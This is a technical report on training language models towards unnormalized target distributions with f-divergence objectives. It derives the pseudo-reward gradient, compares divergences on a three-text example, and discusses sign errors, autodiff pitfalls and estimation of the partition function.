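# Gradient estimation for f-divergence objectives against unnormalized target distributions

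## Fitting a language model to a target known only up to a constant

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. Given the beginning of a text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The probability of a whole text x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. To generate a text, the model repeatedly samples a token from these probabilities and appends it to the text so far. Developers often want a different distribution from the one that pretraining produced, for instance one without insults, or one whose programs compile. They can often write down how probable each text should be relative to every other text, but have no practical way to generate texts in those proportions. Distribution matching trains a model towards such a distribution, using texts sampled from the model itself or from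 a similar one.

### Scoring without sampling

The model under training is the policy, written π, a term borrowed from reinforcement learning. It permits two operations: sampling a text, and computing the exact probability π(x) of any given text. Training starts from a pretrained base model, written a. The distribution to match is the target p. What the developer actually has is an unnormalized target P, a function that assigns a non-negative number to every text. The target follows by division:

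p(x) = P(x)/Z, where Z = Σₓ P(x)

The constant Z, the partition function, is the sum of P over all texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of twenty tokens, too many to sum over directly. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, note that P alone gives the ratio p(x)/p(x′) for any two texts, because Z cancels. But p(x) itself is unknown without Z, and even with Z there is no direct way to draw a text from p. Sampling token by token requires the probability of the next token given the tokens so far, and computing it under p means summing over every possible continuation.

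For simple targets, one can sample exactly by drawing texts from the base model and discarding those that do not fit. The rarer the fitting texts, the more samples this takes. Khalifa and colleagues drew a million texts from GPT-2 and kept the roughly 5,000 that contained the word "amazing", which took two days of processing. GPT-2 produces "amusing" in about 6 texts out of 100,000, so this method would need about 17,000 draws for each text it keeps. Training a policy to match the target moves most of that computation into training.

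### An example with three texts

Suppose that only three texts exist, A, B and C, with the values below. We can then compute Z directly as 0.7 + 0.3 + 1.0 = 2.

| Text | Policy π | Unnormalized target P | Target p | w = p/π | u = π/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.2 |

In this report, the density ratio w(x) = p(x)/π(x) is always the target probability of a text x divided by its policy probability. Text C should make up half of the output but makes up a tenth, so w(C) = 5. Text A comes up twice as often as it should, so w(A) = 1/2. The inverse ratio is u(x) = π(x)/p(x). If the policy matched the target, both ratios would equal 1 for every text.

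An f-divergence condenses these ratios into one number:

D_f(π‖p) = E over x from p of f(π(x)/p(x))

E is the expectation, the average over texts weighted by their probability under p, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions coincide. Choosing f(t) = −log t gives the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖π), and f(t) = t log t gives the reverse KL, KL(π‖p). In the example, the forward KL is 0.52, and its only positive contribution comes from C, which the policy produces too rarely. The reverse KL is 0.38, and its largest contribution comes from A, which the policy produces too often. In general, the forward KL is large when the policy misses parts of the target, and the reverse KL is large when the policy produces texts that are unlikely under the target. Total variation and the Jensen–Shannon divergence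 are also f-divergences.

*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) calls a family of policies well-specified if some parameter setting reproduces the target exactly. Every divergence can then reach zero, and the choice of f affects only how training gets there. If the family does not contain the target, the best attainable policy can differ from one divergence to the next. This second case is probably more common in real training runs. For instance, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on their 5,000 "amazing" texts and came to doubt that its architecture could learn well to place a given word somewhere in a text.

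### Three common targets

The simplest target applies a yes/no test to the base model:

P(x) = a(x)·b(x)

where b(x) = 1 if the text passes and 0 if it fails. The test might be that the text contains no curse word. Failing texts get probability zero, and passing texts keep their proportions to one another. Khalifa and colleagues showed that, of all distributions in which every text passes, this one lies closest to the base model as measured by KL(p‖a). Z also has a plain meaning here, namely the fraction of the base model's texts that pass. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, as the test. Their target consists of the base model's correct proofs in their original proportions.

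The definition above needs an extra term for filtered targets, because an ordinary language model gives every text positive probability, including texts with p(x) = 0. The term is the policy's total probability on those texts, multiplied by f′(∞), the slope that f approaches as t goes to infinity. This slope is 0 for f(t) = −log t and infinite for f(t) = t log t, so the reverse KL to a filtered target is infinite throughout training.

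Many preferences are a matter of degree. A reward r(x) expresses them as a number for each text, and it usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two texts people prefer. The reward-tilted target is

P(x) = a(x)·exp(r(x)/β)

with a positive constant β that sets how strongly the reward counts. Go and colleagues took r(x) to be the logarithm of φ(x), the probability of positive sentiment according to a classifier, and set β = 0.1. The exponential factor is then φ(x)¹⁰, which is about 357 times larger for a text rated 0.9 than for one rated 0.5. Small values of β make for steep targets.

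This target is also the optimum of a procedure that does not mention it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) commonly maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the base model, E[r] − β·KL(π‖a). Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, proved that maximizing this objective is the same as minimizing the reverse KL to the tilted target. The proof writes out KL(π‖p) with the formula for p and collects terms:

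E[r] − β·KL(π‖a) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖p)

Since β·log Z does not depend on the policy, raising the left side lowers KL(π‖p). The identity holds for the three texts. At the start of training with β = 1, π = a and the penalty is zero. The factors P/a are 1, 1.5 and 10, so the rewards, which are their logarithms, are 0, 0.41 and 2.30, and the expected reward is 0.31. The right side is also 0.31, since log 2 = 0.69 and the reverse KL is 0.38.

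The tilted form can represent many targets. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that, with b(x) as the reward, it approaches the filtered target as β goes to zero. A reward equal to β·log(P/a) produces any target P, provided that the base model gives some probability to every text that P allows. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a reward of this kind, a correction to the log-density, to turn a reference distribution into a chosen mixture of two Gaussians.

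A third kind of target deals with requirements on the output as a whole, such as that half of all generated biographies be about women. No single biography can meet or violate that. Khalifa and colleagues describe such requirements through features φᵢ(x), for example φ(x) = 1 if the biography is about a woman and 0 otherwise, and demand that each feature have a given average under p. The closest distribution to the base model that satisfies the demand belongs to an exponential family:

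P(x) = a(x)·exp(Σᵢ λᵢφᵢ(x))

To find the coefficients λᵢ, they draw a large batch from the base model, weight each text by its exponential factor, and adjust the coefficients until the weighted feature averages match their targets. With one yes/no feature, the coefficient can be calculated directly. Their base model wrote 7.4% of its biographies about women, so reaching 50% requires weighting those texts by a factor of 0.926/0.074, about 12.5, which gives λ ≈ 2.5. Korbak and colleagues argue that a reward computed text by text cannot express a requirement of this sort. That is true of the requirement, but once λ is known, the formula is another tilted target, with λφ(x) in place of r(x)/β.

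### Why fix the target in advance

Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, warned that training a model to maximize the expected value of P, rather than to match p, tends to concentrate all the probability on a few texts. In the example, it would put all the probability on C, where matching p would put half. Khalifa and colleagues saw this happen with GPT-2 and a test for "very positive" text. All 10,000 samples from a policy trained to maximize P were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism, while the samples they print from the policy trained to match p each appeared once. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that even a reward that captures human preferences perfectly has this degenerate optimum.

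Learned rewards are imperfect, and the explicit formula also shows in advance how their errors change the optimum. If the reward model overrates a text by an amount e, the tilted target multiplies that text's weight by exp(e/β). With β = 0.1, an error of 0.5 means a factor of about 148. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) derives an extra factor of this kind for a misspecified reward, and constructs a case in which tilting lowers the true acceptance rate although the reward looked predictive in training. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) analyses the trade-off between quality and distance from the base model, and finds that errors among the highest-reward texts do by far the most harm. Both results concern the optimum, so they hold whichever training algorithm is used.

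The formula also helps diagnose why a trained model disappoints. Either the target was wrong or the policy failed to reach it, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley stress that these are separate failures with different remedies. In the biography example, the policy clearly failed to reach the target. The target was balanced by construction, but only about 36% of the trained policy's biographies were about women. Neither the formula nor a more accurate estimator corrects a bad reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point about the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy can follow a faulty reward but does not correct the reward. A more accurate estimator will bring a policy closer to its target even if the target is badly chosen.

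### From DPG to surrogate losses

Parshakova and colleagues began this line of work in 2019 with Distributional Policy Gradient (DPG), which minimizes the forward KL, and tested it on binary strings of length 30. In 2020 Khalifa and colleagues applied DPG to GPT-2 with the filtered and exponential-family targets, calling the approach Generation with Distributional Control. The proof about KL-penalized reinforcement learning followed in 2022, though Ziegler and colleagues had mentioned the tilted optimum without deriving it in 2019. In 2023 Go and colleagues extended DPG to every f-divergence (f-DPG). Kruszewski and colleagues then applied a one-parameter version, α-DPG, to theorem proving. Most recently, Fawkes and Hartford (2026) constructed a surrogate loss for each f-divergence in *f-Trajectory Balance*. The expected gradient of this loss equals that of the divergence when the samples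 come from the current policy, and its minimum stays at the target when they come from another model with broad enough coverage.

### Four quantities to estimate

All of these methods train the policy by gradient descent, changing its parameters in small steps that reduce the divergence. The exact gradient is an average over all texts, so training has to estimate it from a batch of samples. In f-DPG, each sample x contributes its score, the gradient of log π(x) with respect to the policy's parameters, which is the direction that makes x more probable. The score is multiplied by a pseudo-reward, −f′(π(x)/p(x)), which sets how far the step goes in that direction or against it. Often the samples come from a proposal q, such as an older copy of the policy. Importance weighting then multiplies each contribution by π(x)/q(x), so that an average over samples from q estimates the average under π.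 Very unequal weights make the estimate less precise. The effective sample size, commonly computed as (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w, is the number of equally weighted samples that would give about the same precision. Ten texts from the example policy in exact proportion (seven A, two B, one C), weighted by w to represent the target, have an effective sample size of about 3.6.

The pseudo-reward contains p(x), so computing it requires estimating Z from the same kind of samples. In the example, about 35% of batches of ten samples contain no C, the text that accounts for half of Z.

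Subtracting a well-chosen constant baseline from the pseudo-reward makes the gradient estimate vary less between batches. Probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are, so the score averages to zero over the policy's own samples and the subtraction doesn't change the expected gradient. The usual baseline is the average pseudo-reward, which is itself unknown in most cases.

To check whether training has worked, a developer needs to know the divergence between the policy and the target p, which measures how far apart they still are. The developer has no samples from p to compare with the policy's texts, so this divergence is also an average that they have to estimate from weighted samples.

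## The gradient formula and the reward each divergence gives

An f-divergence is an average over the target, which the developer has no practical way to sample from. Go and colleagues proved that, for any f, the gradient of the divergence can be written as an average over the policy's own texts. This result gives the pseudo-reward −f′(π(x)/p(x)). For a fixed target, the choice of divergence affects the training step only through this pseudo-reward.

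### Deriving the formula

Let ∇ stand for the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and let E_π and E_p stand for averages over texts from the policy and from the target. Suppose at first that both distributions give every text a positive probability. The divergence is then

D_f(π‖p) = Σₓ p(x)·f(π(x)/p(x))

The target does not depend on the parameters, so only the ratio inside f changes during training. By the chain rule, the gradient of f(π(x)/p(x)) is f′(π(x)/p(x))·∇π(x)/p(x). The p(x) in the denominator cancels the p(x) in front of f, which leaves

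∇D_f(π‖p) = Σₓ f′(π(x)/p(x))·∇π(x)

This is still a sum over all possible texts. The last step uses the identity ∇π(x) = π(x)·∇log π(x), which is the rule for differentiating a logarithm. It puts a factor π(x) into every term, and a sum weighted by π(x) is an average over the policy's samples:

∇D_f(π‖p) = E_π[f′(π(x)/p(x))·∇log π(x)]

If p(x) is known for each sampled text, a batch of samples gives an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side. The formula uses the value of P(x) but not its derivative, so it also works with a non-differentiable test, such as a proof checker that only accepts or rejects.

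Wang, Liu and Liu (2018) already derived nearly the same result in *Variational Inference with Tail-adaptive f-Divergence*. Variational inference approximates a complicated distribution with a simpler one, often over continuous quantities such as the weights of a neural network. Wang, Liu and Liu write the divergence as E_π[g(w)], where g is a convex function of the density ratio w = p/π, and their gradient formula multiplies each score by w·g′(w) − g(w). Setting g(w) = w·f(1/w) gives the same divergence as f, and the multiplier simplifies to −f′(1/w), which is the pseudo-reward.

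Wang and colleagues also proved that this multiplier never decreases as w grows, and that every differentiable increasing function of w is the multiplier for some f-divergence. So for any f, a text that the policy underproduces never gets a lower pseudo-reward than one it overproduces, but the choice of f determines how far apart the two rewards are.

Go and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and say that their version is more general. It covers texts that the policy can produce but that have zero probability under the target, which are very common when the target is filtered.

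### Texts that the target rules out

For texts with p(x) = 0, the divergence has an extra term, f′(∞) times the policy's total probability on those texts. The gradient of this term is the sum of π(x)·f′(∞)·∇log π(x) over the same texts. Each summand has the same form as the summands for texts with p(x) > 0, with f′(∞) in place of f′(π(x)/p(x)). The theorem therefore holds for all texts if we define f′(π(x)/p(x)) when p(x) = 0 as f′(∞), the limit of the slope of f as the ratio grows.

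Policy samples cannot reveal texts that the target allows but the policy can never produce. To prevent such texts from causing problems, the theorem requires either that every policy in the family gives positive probability to every text the target allows, or that the set of texts the policy can produce is the same for all parameter settings. An ordinary language model meets both conditions, because the softmax that produces its token probabilities never outputs exactly zero. A policy that samples only from the k most probable tokens can violate both, because those tokens change during training.

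The reverse KL to a filtered target is infinite whenever the model gives a filtered-out text any positive probability, because its slope, log t + 1, grows without limit. If a developer filters out text A in the three-text example, the divergence stays infinite even if training lowers A's probability to one in a billion. The pseudo-reward of A is minus infinity, so a batch that contains even one A has no usable gradient.

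Go and colleagues therefore left the reverse KL out of their experiments with filtered targets. They tested the reverse KL on the same word constraints with a tilted target, using b(x) as the reward. If β = 0.1, for example, that target multiplies the base probability of passing texts by e¹⁰, about 22,000, relative to failing ones. Failing texts keep a small positive probability, so every pseudo-reward stays finite.

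In contrast, the forward KL has f′(∞) = 0, so failing texts in the batch contribute nothing to the step unless the developer subtracts a baseline. Without one, their probability falls only because the passing texts gain probability.

### The sign of the update

The gradient points in the direction in which the divergence grows fastest, so descent subtracts it. With parameters θ and learning rate η, the update for one sample x is

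θ ← θ − η·f′(π(x)/p(x))·∇log π(x)

The parameters move by η times the pseudo-reward times the score. The pseudocode in the preprint by Go and colleagues has a plus sign before f′ where there should be a minus, so an implementation that copied it would increase the divergence. The preprint also drops a minus sign from the gradient where it introduces the baseline. Korbak and colleagues' algorithm for the forward KL has the correct sign.

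The three-text example confirms this. The policy has one adjustable number θₓ per text, with π(x) proportional to exp(θₓ). The gradient of the forward KL with respect to θₓ is π(x) − p(x), which is 0.35 for A, 0.05 for B and −0.40 for C. Subtracting the gradient once, with η = 1, lowers the forward KL from 0.52 to 0.27, while adding it raises the forward KL to 0.83.

### Forward KL as importance weighting

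For the forward KL, f′(t) = −1/t, and the pseudo-reward is the density ratio itself:

∇KL(p‖π) = −E_π[w(x)·∇log π(x)]

The same formula follows from ordinary fine-tuning. If samples from the target were available, the developer could minimize the forward KL by maximum likelihood, raising the log-probability of each sample, and the gradient would be −E_p[∇log π(x)]. Importance weighting uses samples from the policy instead and counts each one w(x) times. If ten samples match the example policy's probabilities exactly, the seven A's count as 3.5 texts, the two B's as 1.5 and the one C as 5. The gradient step is then the same as for fine-tuning on ten texts in the target's proportions.

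This is the original DPG, which Korbak and colleagues write with P(x)/π(x) instead of w(x). The two weights differ by the constant factor Z, which changes the size of the step but not its direction.

DPG uses P(x)/π(x) in its update where a policy gradient would use a reward, but it does not maximize the average of this pseudo-reward. That average over the policy's samples is Σₓ π(x)·P(x)/π(x) = Z for every policy that covers the target. Korbak and colleagues explain that the pseudo-reward, unlike an ordinary reward, changes with the policy's parameters. The gradient of its average therefore includes E_π[∇(P(x)/π(x))] in addition to the usual product of reward and score. The two terms sum to zero because the average is constant. DPG keeps only the product of reward and score, and an implementation has to treat the pseudo-reward as a fixed number at each step.

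### Reverse KL as reinforcement learning with a penalty

For the reverse KL, f′(t) = log t + 1, so the pseudo-reward is log w(x) − 1. With the tilted target p(x) = a(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z, this becomes

log w(x) − 1 = r(x)/β − log(π(x)/a(x)) − log Z − 1

The terms −log Z and −1 are the same for every text, so they don't affect the expected gradient, because the score averages to zero. Multiplying the rest by β gives r(x) − β·log(π(x)/a(x)), which is the text's reward minus a penalty for making it more probable than the base model does. On average, a reverse-KL step is therefore a step of REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, on the RLHF objective, up to the factor β. In the example at the start of training, with β = 1, log w is −0.69, −0.29 and 1.61 for A, B and C, which is each text's reward minus log Z = 0.69.

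The penalized reward also depends on the parameters through log π(x). The term this adds to the gradient, −β·E_π[∇log π(x)], is zero in this case, so reinforcement-learning code can treat the penalized reward as fixed and still follow the gradient of the objective it maximizes.

### Comparing the pseudo-rewards

The table gives the pseudo-rewards for four divergences, first as formulas and then for the three texts. The last column applies to any text that has zero probability under the target.

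| Divergence | f(t) | Pseudo-reward | A (w = 0.5) | B (w = 0.75) | C (w = 5) | Excluded (w = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log t | w | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 0 |
| Reverse KL | t log t | log w − 1 | −1.69 | −1.29 | 0.61 | −∞ |
| Total variation | 0.5·abs(1 − t) | 0.5 if w > 1, −0.5 if w < 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | t log(2t/(t + 1)) + log(2/(t + 1)) | log(1 + w) − log 2 | −0.29 | −0.13 | 1.10 | −0.69 |

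The Jensen–Shannon entry follows Go and colleagues and is twice the usual definition, but the factor of two only rescales the step. For total variation, f has a corner at t = 1, so it has no derivative there. Go and colleagues argue that the parameter settings at which some text has a ratio of exactly 1 are too rare to matter in practice.

The pseudo-rewards differ most at extreme ratios. A text with w = 1,000 gets a pseudo-reward of 1,000 under the forward KL, about 6 under the reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon, and 0.5 under total variation. Rare values as large as 1,000 make forward-KL gradient estimates noisy. A text with w = 0.001 gets almost nothing under the forward KL, −7.9 under the reverse KL, −0.69 under Jensen–Shannon and −0.5 under total variation. Jensen–Shannon resembles the reverse KL for underproduced texts, but its pseudo-reward for overproduced texts is bounded below.

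Adding a constant to a whole row does not change the expected update, so the sign of a single entry is not enough to determine whether a text will become more probable. For the policy with one number per text, the expected change in θₓ is η·π(x) times the pseudo-reward of x minus the policy's average pseudo-reward, that is, η·π(x)·(pseudo-reward of x − average pseudo-reward). With η = 1, the expected changes for A, B and C are −0.35, −0.05 and +0.40 under the forward KL, and −0.22, +0.02 and +0.20 under the reverse KL.

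The two divergences thus move B's number in opposite directions. The reverse KL raises it because B's log-ratio, −0.29, is above the policy's average of −0.38, which A pulls down. B's probability rises from 0.20 to about 0.23 under both divergences, because it also depends on the other two numbers, and A's drops sharply. It has to fall later in training, since its target is 0.15. This policy family is well-specified, so both divergences eventually lead along different paths to the target.

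### The alpha family

The forward and reverse KL belong to a family of divergences with one parameter, α. The pseudo-reward of each member, shifted so that it is zero at w = 1, is

(w^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)

At α = 0 this equals w − 1, the pseudo-reward of the forward KL minus 1. As α approaches 1 it approaches log w, which is that of the reverse KL plus 1. The shifts are harmless. Adding c·(t − 1) to f changes f′ by the constant c but leaves the divergence as it was, because π and p both sum to one. The function f behind this pseudo-reward is

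f(t) = (t^α − αt + α − 1)/(α(α − 1))

with the limits −log t + t − 1 at α = 0 and t log t − t + 1 at α = 1. Halfway between them, at α = 0.5, the divergence is a multiple of the squared Hellinger distance, which sums the squared differences between √π(x) and √p(x). The pseudo-reward is then 2(√w − 1), or −0.59 for A, −0.27 for B and 2.47 for C.

Values of α between 0 and 1 reduce both extremes of the pseudo-reward. At α = 0.5, a text with w = 1,000 gets a pseudo-reward of about 61, compared with 999 at α = 0. An excluded text gets −1/(1 − α), which is −2 at α = 0.5, −10 at α = 0.9 and −100 at α = 0.99. A developer with a filtered target can therefore approach the reverse KL as closely as desired while keeping every pseudo-reward finite. This is relevant to α-DPG, which Kruszewski and colleagues applied to their filtered target of correct proofs.

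Papers differ on which KL divergence they place at each end of the family. Fawkes and Hartford place the forward KL, KL(p‖π), at α = 0 and the reverse KL, KL(π‖p), at α = 1, as this report does. Wang and colleagues swap the two, so their α equals 1 − α in this report's notation. They also call KL(p‖π) the reverse direction, since variational inference normally minimizes KL(π‖p). Setting α = 0.9 therefore gives a divergence close to KL(π‖p) in Fawkes and Hartford's convention and close to KL(p‖π) in Wang and colleagues'. Only α = 0.5 gives the same divergence in both. Raising α makes the policy cover less of the target in Fawkes and Hartford's convention and more of it in Wang and colleagues'.

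### Why differentiating an estimate can give the wrong gradient

Estimating the divergence from a batch of policy samples and differentiating the estimate automatically, with a library such as PyTorch, generally gives the wrong gradient, even when the estimate is unbiased. Tang and Munos (2025) showed this in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. They found the mistake in the pseudocode of several papers and warned that it might affect open-source projects, including TRL and Open Instruct, two code bases for training language models. They study the KL penalty that keeps a policy near a reference model, but the same argument applies when the target p replaces the reference.

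For a text x sampled from the policy, log(π(x)/p(x)) is an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL. Since log p(x) does not depend on the parameters, the derivative of this estimate is the score, ∇log π(x), which averages to zero over samples from the policy. An update that uses this derivative therefore contains only noise and no information about the target.

The reason is that the parameters affect both the value computed for each text in an average over policy samples and how often each text is sampled. The library holds the batch fixed, so it differentiates only the values and misses the change in sampling frequency. For the reverse KL, the whole gradient comes from that change. The proof of the theorem avoids this problem because it starts from a sum over all texts, weighted by a target that does not depend on the parameters.

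The same calculation works for any f. With samples from the policy, the estimate of the divergence is w·f(1/w). Its derivative is the score multiplied by f′(1/w) − w·f(1/w), but the correct multiplier is f′(1/w). For the reverse KL, the incorrect multiplier is 1 for every text, so its contribution averages to zero.

Many implementations use a less noisy estimate of the reverse KL, log(π(x)/p(x)) + p(x)/π(x) − 1. The added terms average to zero, so the estimate remains unbiased. Its derivative is the score minus w(x) times the score. On average that is the gradient of the forward KL (which Tang and Munos call the reverse KL), so the developer minimizes the opposite divergence from the one intended. This average gradient comes entirely from the terms added to reduce noise. Multiplying them by a constant λ would leave the divergence estimate unbiased but multiply the average gradient by λ, so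 with λ = 0 the gradient would be only noise.

When the KL is the whole objective and the family is well-specified, this mistake changes only the path training takes, because both directions reach zero at the same policy. When the KL is a penalty alongside a reward, the mistake also changes the optimum. The correct optimum is proportional to a(x)·exp(r(x)/β), while the wrong direction gives β·a(x)/(c − r(x)), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. For the three texts with β = 1, the correct optimum is the target, with probabilities 0.35, 0.15 and 0.50, while the wrong direction gives 0.28, 0.10 and 0.62. The policy would produce C too often at any batch size.

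Tang and Munos confirmed these predictions on problems small enough to compute the exact gradient. With more samples, the error of the correct estimators kept shrinking, while the error of the incorrect ones levelled off. When they trained a policy only to reduce the KL, differentiating the simple log-ratio made the divergence grow over time, probably because the parameters drifted at random. Differentiating the less noisy estimate reduced the divergence, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. With a reward added, neither incorrect method brought the policy closer to the correct optimum. For language models, they report that the correct gradient makes a significant difference when the KL is large, for instance when a policy is trained on its own samples to imitate another model.

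One way to get the right gradient is to give the library a loss whose derivative is correct by construction:

loss = stop(f′(π(x)/p(x)))·log π(x)

The function stop(·) makes the library treat its argument as a constant, so differentiation produces f′ times the score, as the theorem requires. The value of this loss does not estimate the divergence, so plotting it shows little about progress. For the reverse KL, the loss ½·(log(π(x)/p(x)))² also works, because its derivative is log(π(x)/p(x)) times the score, which has the correct average. Its value is a biased estimate of the divergence, averaging 0.31 in the example where the reverse KL is 0.38. Fawkes and Hartford extended this construction to all f-divergences.

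Tang and Munos describe another mistake, which arises because texts are sequences of tokens. The reverse KL between two distributions over texts is the expected sum, over positions, of the KL between their next-token distributions. Some implementations compute a gradient for each position separately and add the results, which omits each token's influence on everything after it.

Suppose the policy matches the target's distribution over the first token, but its continuations match the target poorly after one particular first token and exactly after all the others. The separate gradient for the first position is zero. The full gradient makes that one token less probable, because choosing it less often lowers the expected divergence later in the text. The theorem includes this effect because x is the whole text. An implementation computes one pseudo-reward from the probability of the complete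 text and multiplies it by the sum of the scores of all the tokens in the text.

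## Estimating the partition function

Z is the only unknown in the density ratio, w(x) = P(x)/(Z·π(x)). An estimate of Z from the training samples can be far off when the policy rarely produces the texts that contribute most to Z. How much this error matters depends on the divergence and on whether there is a single Z or a separate one for every prompt.

### Averaging P/π over samples

As noted for DPG, the average of P/π over the policy's own texts is Z:

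Z = Σₓ P(x) = Σₓ π(x)·P(x)/π(x) = E_π[P(x)/π(x)]

In the three-text example, P/π is 1 for A, 1.5 for B and 10 for C. Their average under the policy is 0.7·1 + 0.2·1.5 + 0.1·10 = 2, which is Z.

The identity holds only if the policy can produce every text with P(x) > 0 and the samples come from π. If a developer samples only from the two most probable texts, A and B, but still divides by the full model's π(x), the average converges to 1.11 instead of 2. Samplers that discard improbable tokens cause the same problem in real language models.

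Go and colleagues keep a running average over all samples since the start of training. After the N-th sample x, the estimate Ẑ changes as follows:

Ẑ ← ((N − 1)·Ẑ + P(x)/π(x))/N

Each ratio uses the policy that produced its sample. Ratios from older policies remain usable because their expected value is also Z. The running average is therefore unbiased at every N, even though the policy keeps changing.

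Ẑ is less precise the further the policy is from the target, so Z is hardest to estimate at the start of training. With N samples from a fixed policy, the relative standard error of Ẑ is √(V/N), where V is the variance of w under the policy. In the example V is about 1.79, so the error is 42% with ten samples and 4% with a thousand. If the policy matched the target, P/π would equal Z for every text and one sample would be enough.

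### What ten samples give

The estimate averages exactly 2, the correct value, over all ten-sample batches, but it is near 1.1 in the roughly 35% of batches that contain no C. It is near 2 in batches with one C and near 2.9 in batches with two.

Most pseudo-rewards depend on 1/Z or another nonlinear function of Z, and plugging an unbiased estimate Ẑ into such a function generally gives a biased result. In an example with Z = 2 and ten samples, 1/Ẑ averages about 0.59 instead of 0.5, and log Ẑ averages 0.61 instead of 0.69. The bias in log Ẑ also affects estimates of the distance to the target. Both biases shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N, faster than the random error. With a thousand samples, the bias of 1/Ẑ is about 0.2% of the true value.

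Computing Ẑ from the same batch as the gradient step adds another bias. For the forward KL, each sample is then weighted by its P/π divided by the batch average of P/π, which is called self-normalized importance sampling. In a typical batch without C, the weights are about 0.9 for A and 1.35 for B, instead of the correct 0.5 and 0.75, so the policy looks much closer to the target than it is. In a batch with two or more C's, Ẑ is too large, so each C gets too little weight. Averaged over all batches of ten, a step with learning rate 1 changes C's parameter by 0.28, compared with 0.40 for the exact gradient. A running average over thousands of samples largely avoids this bias, because each batch has little influence on the average.

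### How an error in Z changes the divergence

Let c be the estimate divided by the true value, so that c < 1 means an underestimate, and suppose that c stays fixed for a while. The developer then uses P(x)/(cZ) = p(x)/c in place of p(x). The inverse ratio u becomes cu, and the expected gradient becomes

E_π[f′(c·u(x))·∇log π(x)]

This is the exact gradient of another f-divergence, generated by

g(t) = (f(ct) − f(c))/c

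The function g is convex, g(1) = 0, and its derivative is f′(ct). Training with a fixed wrong Z therefore minimizes a different divergence to the same target. If f is strictly convex, g is too, and the new divergence is zero only when π = p. The optimum is then unchanged if the policy family contains p. Otherwise, the best policy can change, as it can with any change of divergence.

For the forward KL, g(t) is −(log t)/c, so the error only scales the step by 1/c. Adjusting the learning rate can compensate for this, so Khalifa and colleagues used P in place of p. For the reverse KL, g(t) is t log t + (t − 1)·log c, and the second term changes neither the divergence nor the expected gradient, so RLHF doesn't require an estimate of Z.

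The other members of the alpha family behave like the forward KL. Replacing w by w/c in their pseudo-reward multiplies it by c^(−(1−α)) and adds a constant. At α = 0.5, estimating Z as 1.11 instead of 2 makes the step 1.34 times as long. As α approaches 1, the factor approaches 1 and the error in Z stops mattering.

An error in the estimate of Z does change the Jensen–Shannon objective, whose pseudo-reward becomes log(1 + w/c) − log 2. When c is very small, this is close to log w plus a constant, which is the pseudo-reward of the reverse KL. When c is very large, it is close to w/c plus a constant, which corresponds to a scaled-down forward KL. Underestimating Z therefore moves Jensen–Shannon towards the reverse KL, and overestimating Z moves it towards the forward KL.

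The example confirms this. The table gives the expected parameter changes for A, B and C with a learning rate of 1, first with the correct Z and then with the estimate fixed at 1.11 (c = 0.556).

| Divergence | Z = 2 (correct) | Estimate 1.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −0.35, −0.05, +0.40 | −0.63, −0.09, +0.72 |
| Reverse KL | −0.22, +0.02, +0.20 | −0.22, +0.02, +0.20 |
| Jensen–Shannon | −0.119, −0.003, +0.122 | −0.146, +0.001, +0.145 |
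| Total variation | −0.07, −0.02, +0.09 | −0.21, +0.14, +0.07 |

The forward-KL changes are all 1.8 times as large, and the reverse-KL changes are the same. Under Jensen–Shannon, the change for B becomes slightly positive, as it is under the reverse KL.

Total variation is the most vulnerable of the four to a wrong estimate, because its f is made of two straight lines and so is not strictly convex. The error moves the threshold between negative and positive pseudo-rewards from w = 1 to w = c. In the example, B (w = 0.75) is above the new threshold, so its parameter rises although the policy already produces B too often. If training follows the expected gradient in small steps, it stops when the probability of A has fallen to 0.63, because all three ratios then exceed the threshold of 0.556, every text gets the same pseudo-reward, and the expected gradient is zero. The policy's three probabilities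 are then roughly 0.63, 0.25 and 0.12, and its total variation distance from the target has fallen only from 0.40 to 0.38.

A smaller error in Z leaves a smaller gap. If Z is 1% too low, training can stop at a distance of up to about 0.01 from the target. But close to the target, where all the ratios are near 1, even a slight shift of the threshold can reverse the sign for many texts. Go and colleagues saw noisy total-variation gradients and poor convergence in a task where the base model was already close to the target. They attribute this to the hard threshold, which would cause these problems even if Z were exact.

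### A test with a known Z

Go and colleagues checked the running average on a target for which they could calculate Z. This was the tilted target for the word "amazing", with the yes/no test b(x) as the reward. If r is the fraction of base-model texts that contain the word, then

Z = 1 − r + r·exp(1/β)

They trained one set of models with this value and another with the running estimate, using the forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergences. The estimates converged to the true value for all four divergences, and the two sets of models did not differ significantly.

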